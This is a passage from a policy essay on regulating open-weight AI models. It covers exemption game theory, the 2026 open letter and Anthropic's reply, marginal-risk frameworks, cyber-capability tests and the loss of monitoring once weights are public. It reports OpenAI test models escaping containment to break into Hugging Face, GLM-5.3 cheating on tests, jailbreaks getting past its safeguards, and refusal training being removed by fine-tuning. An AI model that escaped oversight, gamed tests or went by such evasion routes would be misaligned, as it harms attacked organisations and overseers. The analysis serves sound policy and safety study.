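Qiu and colleagues also ask what happens when a regulator does set a definite bar. They model the result as a game between two companies. One, the "generalist", has trained a general-purpose model. The other, the "specialist", can fine-tune it for a particular market, such as legal work. The game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a threshold *θ* on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything published, with no restrictions on use). It also sets a penalty *p*, the cost of complying with rules that apply only to models below the threshold. Avoiding *p* is what makes the exemption valuable.
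2. The companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist's share from a closed model is *δ*.
3. The generalist chooses how open to make its model.
4. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

Opening the model costs the generalist some of its revenue, because it can no longer charge for access. It also has to pay for documenting and releasing the model. In return it gains some reputation, *ε*, and saves some of the cost of running the model, *c*, because users now run their own copies. Let *α₀* be the performance of the original model and *α₁* that of the improved one, with revenue equal to *α₁*. For a given *α₁*, meeting the threshold pays when:

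*p* > *θ* × (*δα₁* + *α₀* − *εα₁* − *cα₁*)

The bracketed term is the generalist's net cost of opening the model completely, and *θ* is the fraction of complete openness that the law requires.

For example, suppose *θ* and *δ* are both 0.5, *ε* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01, and fine-tuning adds so little that *α₁* is about the same as *α₀*. The generalist will then open a model with a performance of 1 once the penalty exceeds 0.67, but the penalty must exceed 3.35 for a model with a performance of 5. An exemption large enough to persuade the maker of a weak model to open it may therefore not persuade a company with a strong one.

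For weak models, Qiu and colleagues find combinations of threshold and penalty that leave both companies better off. The generalist opens a model it would otherwise have kept closed, the specialist improves it considerably, and they share more revenue. With a stronger model, a higher threshold can still lead to better fine-tuned versions, but the generalist loses licensing income. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty as a business expense, so both companies lose money. When the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may not release anything.

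These results depend on several simplifications. The model has no competing laboratories, uses particular cost formulas, and reduces openness to a single score, so releasing more data could make up for releasing fewer weights. Qiu and colleagues also treat openness and performance as generally beneficial. They acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider the safety risks of better models, but they leave those risks out of their calculations.

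The model can therefore help predict when an exemption will produce more openness, but not whether the extra openness is worth a missed safety test. It predicts that getting companies to publish their strongest AI models would require exempting them from the most burdensome rules, because those companies have the most to lose by opening them. That is a problem because the strongest models are also likely to be the most dangerous. The exemption could be smaller for a company that gains in other ways from publishing, as NVIDIA does if free AI models help it sell more chips.

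### The open letter of July 2026

The most prominent statement of the argument about power and competition is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that 25 companies and groups published on 24 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), the letter followed reports that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, and many of the most popular ones are Chinese. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and NVIDIA posted it on its website.

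Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say this spreads competition from models to chips, cloud services and applications, and lets customers keep their data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that open models also help people defend against attacks, and that closed models are not inherently safe.

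Closed models can be dangerous too. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models it was testing, whose weights had not been published, had escaped from a closed-off test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The case shows that keeping weights private doesn't remove the need for precautions, which is a better argument for checking closed models than for leaving open ones unchecked.

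The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't ask for an exemption from testing, and they count rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness. But they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could mean two things. If a laboratory test showing that a model can break into networks counts as demonstrating a harm, the signatories could accept a duty to test before release. If someone has to suffer the harm first, the protection will come after the weights have been released.

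Many of the signatories sell something that free models make more valuable. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise sales for chipmakers such as NVIDIA. Lambert (2026) says in *6 months to live for open models* that Microsoft and Meta have business reasons to publish models, because doing so lowers the price of a complement to their other products. Hugging Face hosts open models, while Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in the kind of start-up the letter expects to benefit.

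OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three lead the market for closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, after their absence had become the main story. Both also publish open-weight models. Amazon signed too, although it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

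The list had grown to 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison. That number is limited evidence for their position, because the companies have similar incentives and their opinions are not independent. Their argument about competition could still be right. Masnick thinks that open models may become basic infrastructure for new software, much as Linux did for the internet, and that American restrictions would only ensure that people build on foreign models.

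### Amodei's reply

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published no weights, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition at least for some uses. He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

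He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

Amodei proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. He also proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risks come from a model's tendency to act against what people intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities,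 would be exempt. He added that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

Critics replied that these policies would protect Anthropic's business. Sacks calls the company's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Lambert had made a similar charge about Anthropic's campaign against distillation two weeks before the post. He thought the company was effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, and stood to gain a great deal from one. Masnick and the law firm Mishcon de Reya also find it odd that an industry that trained on other people's books without permission is complaining about distillation.

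The charge is stronger against some measures than others. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors while placing little burden on Anthropic. But mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei's exemption would spare many of the small developers that Sacks says he wants to protect. Kahn describes a later post on X in which Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei also argued that open models only partly spread power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing power.

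Even so, Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The firm favours a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers, but thinks AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. That seems a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, since a rule can be good even if the company proposing it would profit from it.

### Should rules follow capability and size instead?

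Amodei's testing proposal rests on the principle that a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do and what the developer can afford, regardless of how the model is released. Some open-model developers want something similar. Lambert quotes a report that a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model start-up that later signed the letter, argued for exemptions based on capabilities at a June 2026 meeting about the government's testing programme. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules based on capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Mishcon de Reya makes the legal argument that a capability threshold is easier to justify than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm.

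*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends treating open models separately. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without giving equal protection. This is a fair objection to applying the same duties after release, but it is much weaker before release, when developers of both kinds have the model on their own machines and can run the same tests.

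A lawmaker would still need to measure capability. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Quartz (2026) reported. This threshold is convenient because regulators can estimate the number of operations before anyone knows what the model can do. But by Amodei's own account, distillation lets a developer train a much better model than its computing power would normally allow, so a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Fine-tuning a powerful published model may also take very little computing power. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would catch more of these cases, though the developer would have to do some testing to find out whether the full tests applied. Lawmakers could require a cheap screening test first, and expensive tests only for models that scored high on it.

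Rules based on developer size can also conflict with rules based on model capability. A team of three might fine-tune a powerful open model until it is very good at breaking into networks. That model would be dangerous enough to need testing, even though the team is small enough to deserve an exemption. Publicly funding the test would make more sense than skipping it.

The main objection to this approach is that equal rules can burden open developers more, even when they are not small. An open developer often earns less from each model, because other companies can run the same weights and sell access to them. The same testing bill then takes a larger share of its income. Kahn admits that big companies find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Restaurants are a poor comparison, since very few companies can afford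 to train a leading AI model, and losing even two or three would matter.

Delay could hurt open developers as well. Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval, and Lambert expected government reviews to move more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby more effectively. The White House exempted open models about three weeks after he wrote this. An equal delay for every model would not put open models further behind, but if they waited longer than closed ones, a three-month gap between the best of each could grow to four or five months, and customers would have less reason to choose an open model.

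The same test may also be harder for open models to pass. Suppose the rule is that a model must not give useful help with making a dangerous virus. A closed developer could meet it partly by filtering requests to its service, but an open developer would have to show that its model is still safe after strangers have fine-tuned it and removed any filters. There is good reason for this heavier burden, since strangers will be able to do both. Lawmakers can reduce the other burdens with firm deadlines, fees that rise with revenue, and publicly funded tests, but lowering the standard for open models would mean accepting more risk from them than from closed ones.

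## How much danger does an open release add?

Safety tests for open models are worth requiring only if publishing weights can add real danger. Much of what looks dangerous in a model is already available elsewhere. A library book, for example, can also explain how a computer virus spreads. The relevant measure for a release decision is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Researchers have measured it for only a few models, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the model with.

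### The marginal risk framework

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors gave the idea its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted a method that computer-security specialists use to think through threats, and they apply it to one kind of misuse at a time. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, who would attempt it, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and an intelligence agency work differently.
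2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens or could happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does an open model let attackers do something they couldn't do before, and would the existing defences fail to stop it?
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with the help of open models.
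6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors worked through two examples. The first is fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop users made such images long before generative AI, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But open image models let people with no special skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and nobody can withdraw the models. Victims had already come forward. The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

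Their other example is automated searching for software flaws. In early 2024 attackers already had free tools for this, and the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at it with open models. Defenders could run the same searches on their own code and fix what they found. The authors judged the added risk low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Much of the argument in 2026 is about whether those assumptions still hold.

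Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence for the fourth step. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but much of that information was already on the internet. Two experiments found that a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone in gathering information for a biological attack.

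An incomplete study doesn't show that open models increase the risk, but it may still be right that they do. Several of the framework's co-authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, but their criteria are reasonable for judging anyone's evidence. They admit that the framework can't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, or detect a danger that no one has thought of.

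### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

How often an open model refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to its misuse when strangers can change the model, but developers used to rely mainly on that measure. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who still couldn't train such a model from scratch.

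They compared the results with those of three open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

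Fine-tuning made less difference to hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model had to link many steps into a complete attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code might be able to fail that many times without being detected, but on a live network the failures would probably set off alarms.

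According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

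This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it probably exaggerates the difference between gpt-oss and its open rivals, because the researchers did not give the rivals the same extra training. It could also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, because the training sets were fairly small, the software tools around the model were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The result applies to one model in the summer of 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since.

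### How far open models trail on hacking

If open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model that they can run without supervision. The lag is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for more than ten years in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released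 four months earlier.

The longer end of the estimate comes from simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Another leading open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a second-tier closed model released seven months earlier, so the estimate describes the best open model, not a typical one.

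These networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company's. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other tests show that the lag varies with the model and the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, but well behind the strongest closed American models of the time. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In a joint preliminary test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models with strong hacking skills.

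An open release can add risk by making attempts cheaper, even if the model can do nothing new. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build working attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Those organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match such a jump in capability.

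Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after a trial period with chosen security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the results of the company's own tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, and beat two of the leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The difference matters because defenders mainly need to find a flaw to fix it, while attackers also have to exploit it.

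On 29 September, Anthropic researchers reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at exploitation. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

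Anthropic has the same commercial interest here as in its policy proposals. It also chose which techniques to try, and may well have trained its own models to resist them. But the central finding about skill has some independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment of 17 September in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks. Irregular also found that the model broke instructions, and as the headline suggests, a model can sometimes score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

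Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The challenge is fair, because if a warning about attacks is right, some attacks should eventually follow. However, a month is a short time. If the release caused one serious attack every six months on average, and investigators traced every one to the model, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in the first five weeks.

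Investigators also can't always identify the model behind an attack. When Hugging Face first disclosed in July 2026 that it had been hacked, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. News reports that month also covered what the security company Sysdig called the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent, which broke into a server, encrypted files and demanded payment. The first reports didn't establish whether the model in either attack was open or closed. The clearest documented harm from open models is still the fake sexual images. For hacking, tests give a clearer picture of what attackers could do than incident reports give of what they have done.

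### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

The break-in at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models is also the best-known case of an open model helping a defender. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent got in through two weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset-processing system. Over a weekend, it collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal groups of machines. Hugging Face's monitoring, which relies partly on a language model, detected the intrusion.

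The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading closed models, but the material was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. So the team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and attack code in-house, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the investigation in detail.

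The security team had already contained the intrusion when it used GLM-5.2 for the review, as EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) explains. Some news stories exaggerated the model's part. For example, the headline of Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) credits it with stopping the attack.

The incident shows two advantages of open models for defenders. Nobody could refuse the investigators access to GLM-5.2 in an emergency, and they could use it on secret material without sending that material to another company. Closed providers could reduce the risk of refusal by approving security teams in advance, but an approved team would still have to send its data to the provider. Hugging Face has since advised defenders to keep a vetted model ready on their own machines.

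Z.ai makes a broader version of this case. Baptista and Chen report its argument that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to those a few closed-model companies choose. This is a serious point, because volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software and may never get an invitation to something like Project Glasswing. Defenders can also search their own products' source code before anyone else sees it, and one programmer's fix can then protect millions of users.

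But a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations, including hospitals, run old software. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. An unreliable tool is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender. If a model succeeds in 12 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. A defender whose model finds 95 of 100 flaws still leaves five undetected. In early polling cited by Zhang, experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

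How much danger an open release adds varies by release and depends largely on timing. If defenders have had an equally good closed model for several months, many of the flaws that the open model can find will already have fixes. If the open model arrives first, or soon after the closed one, attackers and defenders get the same tool at the same time, and defenders usually have more work to do before it helps them.

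### Why biology is harder to defend

Dario Amodei's worry about open models in biology rests on how long it takes to develop and produce a vaccine. Software companies can write a fix in days and send it out over the internet, but a new vaccine takes much longer. Scientists had the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Europe and North America began that December, which was a record. Factories then had to make billions of doses. If a model helped someone create a new pandemic virus, giving the same model to every vaccine researcher would do little for the people infected in the first few months.

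How much open models increase the risk of such an attack is much less certain than how slow the defence would be. As with the bird flu papers, an attacker needs more than information. Kapoor and colleagues point out that controlling the later, practical steps may do more good than controlling information. The gpt-oss study fits this view, since the fine-tuned model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding what had gone wrong in a procedure.

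AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to anything else. Still, Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models reach the same point, their developers will face the same uncertainty and won't be able to withdraw the models. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

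The fourth step of the framework, evidence of marginal risk, should be applied differently to hacking and biology. With hacking, it may be reasonable to release a model on little evidence and monitor what happens, if the likely attacks are small and people can recover from them. In biology, the first clear evidence might be an outbreak, so a developer should accept much weaker signs of danger as a reason to wait. Those signs must still come from a test of the particular model or an argument about it, because otherwise no capable model could ever be released.

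### What should we compare a new model with?

Suppose an open model and a closed one can each build a working attack in 12 of 100 attempts when no safeguards stop them. Attackers always get past the open model's safeguards but get past the closed model's only one time in ten. Successful attacks then rise from 1.2 per 100 attempts with the closed model, as customers use it, to 12 with the open one. There is no increase if the comparison is with a closed model that has no safeguards, since both models then succeed at the same rate.

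Real studies differ in the same way. For their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which they took as an upper limit on what an attacker could get out of a closed model. That comparison makes gpt-oss look less risky. Fasano and colleagues stressed how well Claude's safeguards held, which makes GLM-5.3 look more risky. Mythos Preview is useful for judging how capable GLM-5.3 is, but we can learn little from it about what criminals could already do, because Anthropic had never offered it to the public.

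*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief that suggested comparing open models with closed models or older technology. Earlier open models have since become an obvious third point of comparison.

| Compared with | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only older tools | All the danger that AI has added | Blames a new model for dangers that existing copies already pose |
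| Earlier open models | The increase over models that nobody can recall | The standard slips with each release |
| Closed models | The effect of publishing weights instead of selling access | The answer depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work |

It is sensible to judge a single release against everything an attacker could actually get otherwise, including the best open model already published and closed services with their safeguards working as well as they do in practice. By that comparison, the gpt-oss release seems to add little danger, because other open models scored about as well on most of the biology tests. GLM-5.3 seems to add more in hacking, because it was ahead of earlier open models and the comparable closed models either had safeguards or were unavailable.

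### When small increases add up

Even a sensible comparison can go wrong if developers repeat it many times. Imagine a rule that allows any release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk. Set the risk at the start to 100. Five developers publish one after another, and each adds exactly 10 per cent to the risk left by the last:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the start |
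|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Second | 110 | 121 | 21% |
| Third | 121 | 133.1 | 33.1% |
| Fourth | 133.1 | 146.4 | 46.4% |
| Fifth | 146.4 | 161.1 | 61.1% |

Every developer passes the test and can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, but together the models have raised the risk by 61 per cent. Three more such releases would bring it to more than double its original level. Wallace and colleagues warned that their own method could miss this kind of increase, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any single one being a clear step up. They advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

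A regulator could do that by fixing the starting point, such as the tools available on a certain date, and limiting the total increase. With a limit of 30 per cent, the third release would fail. Its developer might fairly complain that the first release was allowed to add the same percentage. Blocking a model that is no more dangerous than those already published would also be pointless, since people can use the others. Once the total reaches the limit, the rule should stop only models that would raise the total further.

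The example assumes that nothing else changes between releases, but defenders also work to reduce the risk. If they remove 10 per cent of it after each release, the total after five releases is about 95, slightly lower than at the start. That is plausible for hacking when companies have several months between models to fix flaws. If releases come a few weeks apart, or if the danger is a biological virus and the defence takes years to build, most of the increases will accumulate.

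## What oversight is lost once weights are public?

Defenders can offset the risk from a new model only if someone notices how people misuse it and can respond. A company that hosts its model can do much of this itself, but a developer that publishes weights gives up that ability for every copy someone else runs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views, collected for CAISI through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". How hard they are to monitor depends a good deal on who runs them.

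### Monitoring, banning and filtering

Suppose an attacker asks a hosted model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The provider may block the request with a filter, often a second model that reads requests and answers. If the filter misses it, the provider may notice a pattern in its logs a few days later. It can then close the account and look for others like it. The attacker can open a new account, but that takes time and risks another ban.

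None of this happens if the attacker runs a downloaded copy. The filter is a separate program on the provider's machines, and even if the developer publishes it with the weights, users can leave it out. The developer can't ban someone from using a file they already have, and probably doesn't know they have it. A download counter shows how often people downloaded the file, but not who ran it or why.

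The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can't trace a particular misuse back to its source. The framework was written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights. Z.ai therefore accepts that it loses track of its weights once they are public.

Many people use open models through a cloud company, however, and that company can filter content, log use and ban users much as a closed developer would. An attacker banned by one company can try another or run a private copy. For the largest models, running a private copy requires expensive hardware and some expertise, which is why Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the misuse risk from frontier open models.

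### What closed providers can't see

Closed providers see requests and answers, but not what customers do with the answers. A request to search a network for weaknesses can look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a criminal. Rao and colleagues report that the researchers who described Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, acknowledged that it can't definitively establish what users intend.

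A provider often sells access to another company, which builds a product and deals with the users. The provider may then depend on that company to monitor how people use the model and report what it finds. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent this. Some workshop participants said that many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service.

Even with only a partial view of how its model is used, a closed provider can count similar requests and close an account, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

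### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this is one safeguard that a downloaded copy keeps. But refusal is a learned behaviour, stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can train it away. Only one person has to do this, because they can publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

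Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data had this effect. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. Because every example rewards writing a complete, helpful letter rather than refusing, the model may become more willing to comply with requests in general. The hospital will presumably check that the letters are good, but it may never think to check whether the model now answers questions about poisons that it used to refuse.

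A closed developer that fine-tunes models for customers has the same problem, but it can test the result before switching it on, and its filters still screen the requests. The developer of an open model can warn fine-tuners to repeat the safety tests, and can publish the tests to make that easier. (Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which developers would have to add before release.)

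### Repairing a fault without a recall

Suppose a pharmacist at one hospital notices that a model sometimes writes "milligrams" instead of "micrograms" when it summarises prescriptions, which makes the dose a thousand times too large.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The hospital tells the provider | The hospital may run a derivative, and has to work out whether to tell its maker, the cloud company or the original developer |
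| Diagnosis | The provider reproduces the error and searches its logs for more cases | Anyone with the same weights can reproduce the error, but nobody has logs from every copy |
| Stopgap | The provider adds a check on units to its service | The hospital can add its own check at once, but other users have to hear about the fault first |
| Repair | The provider retrains and tests the model | The developer does the same and publishes new weights, and makers of derivatives then have to repeat their own fine-tuning |
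| Delivery | The provider replaces the model for its customers | Each user decides whether to switch |
| Old version | The provider shuts it down | Copies stay in use for as long as anyone wants them |

With the open model, the hospital doesn't have to wait for a company that may have other priorities, and once it has carefully tested a model, nobody can replace that model with one that makes different mistakes. But Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rest on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them, and each product's maker then has to choose to install the fix.

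A developer can't make every copy of an open model safe, but a law could require it to take the corrective steps within its control. It could have to publish corrected weights within a set time, list the affected versions, and put a warning on the download page. It could also have to alert the cloud companies and large users it knows about, and release the test that reveals the fault so that makers of derivatives can check their own models. The law would have to say how long these duties last, since developers release new models every few months and can't maintain each one for ever.

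This approach suits the dosing error because every hospital wants the fix. As the comparison with Drupal showed, it does much less good if the model's fault is giving dangerous help, and a public warning would tell people who want that help which version to keep. If the model proves able to exploit a flaw in a widely used program, the developer may do more good by privately telling the program's makers first.

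### Reporting incidents without seeing use

Suppose three hospitals report the dosing error. A closed provider can search its logs and might find 400 similar errors in 2 million letters, which would show how common the error is and whom to warn. The developer of an open model has only the three reports. It can test how often the model makes the error, but it can't find out how many patients received a wrong letter.

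Incident reporting is poor for both kinds of model. Participants in the CAISI workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed describe public databases that each have their own criteria, and no central body to receive reports. Companies have little incentive to disclose embarrassing incidents, and one workshop participant complained that monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

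A reporting duty for open developers could sensibly cover whatever they learn from users, outside researchers and their own tests, and require them to provide an address where anyone can send reports. Requiring complete figures on use would be pointless, because developers would have to add software that reports back on users, and users could remove it.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers can also try to control use through the licence. As *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains, Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and change a model but restrict what they may do with it, to prevent harm. Anyone who passes on a derivative is supposed to pass on the restrictions too. Meta's licences for its Llama models also restrict use. A developer that chooses a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 largely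 gives up this control, even if it asks people in the model's description to behave responsibly.

To enforce a licence restriction, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible, and sue them, perhaps in another country. Someone willing to commit a serious crime is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. Licences have more force against businesses with assets and a reputation to lose. *The AI Kill Switch*, from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, warns that companies adopting Chinese open-weight models are binding themselves to contracts. This is a risk for the companies, but it also means the terms constrain them to some extent.

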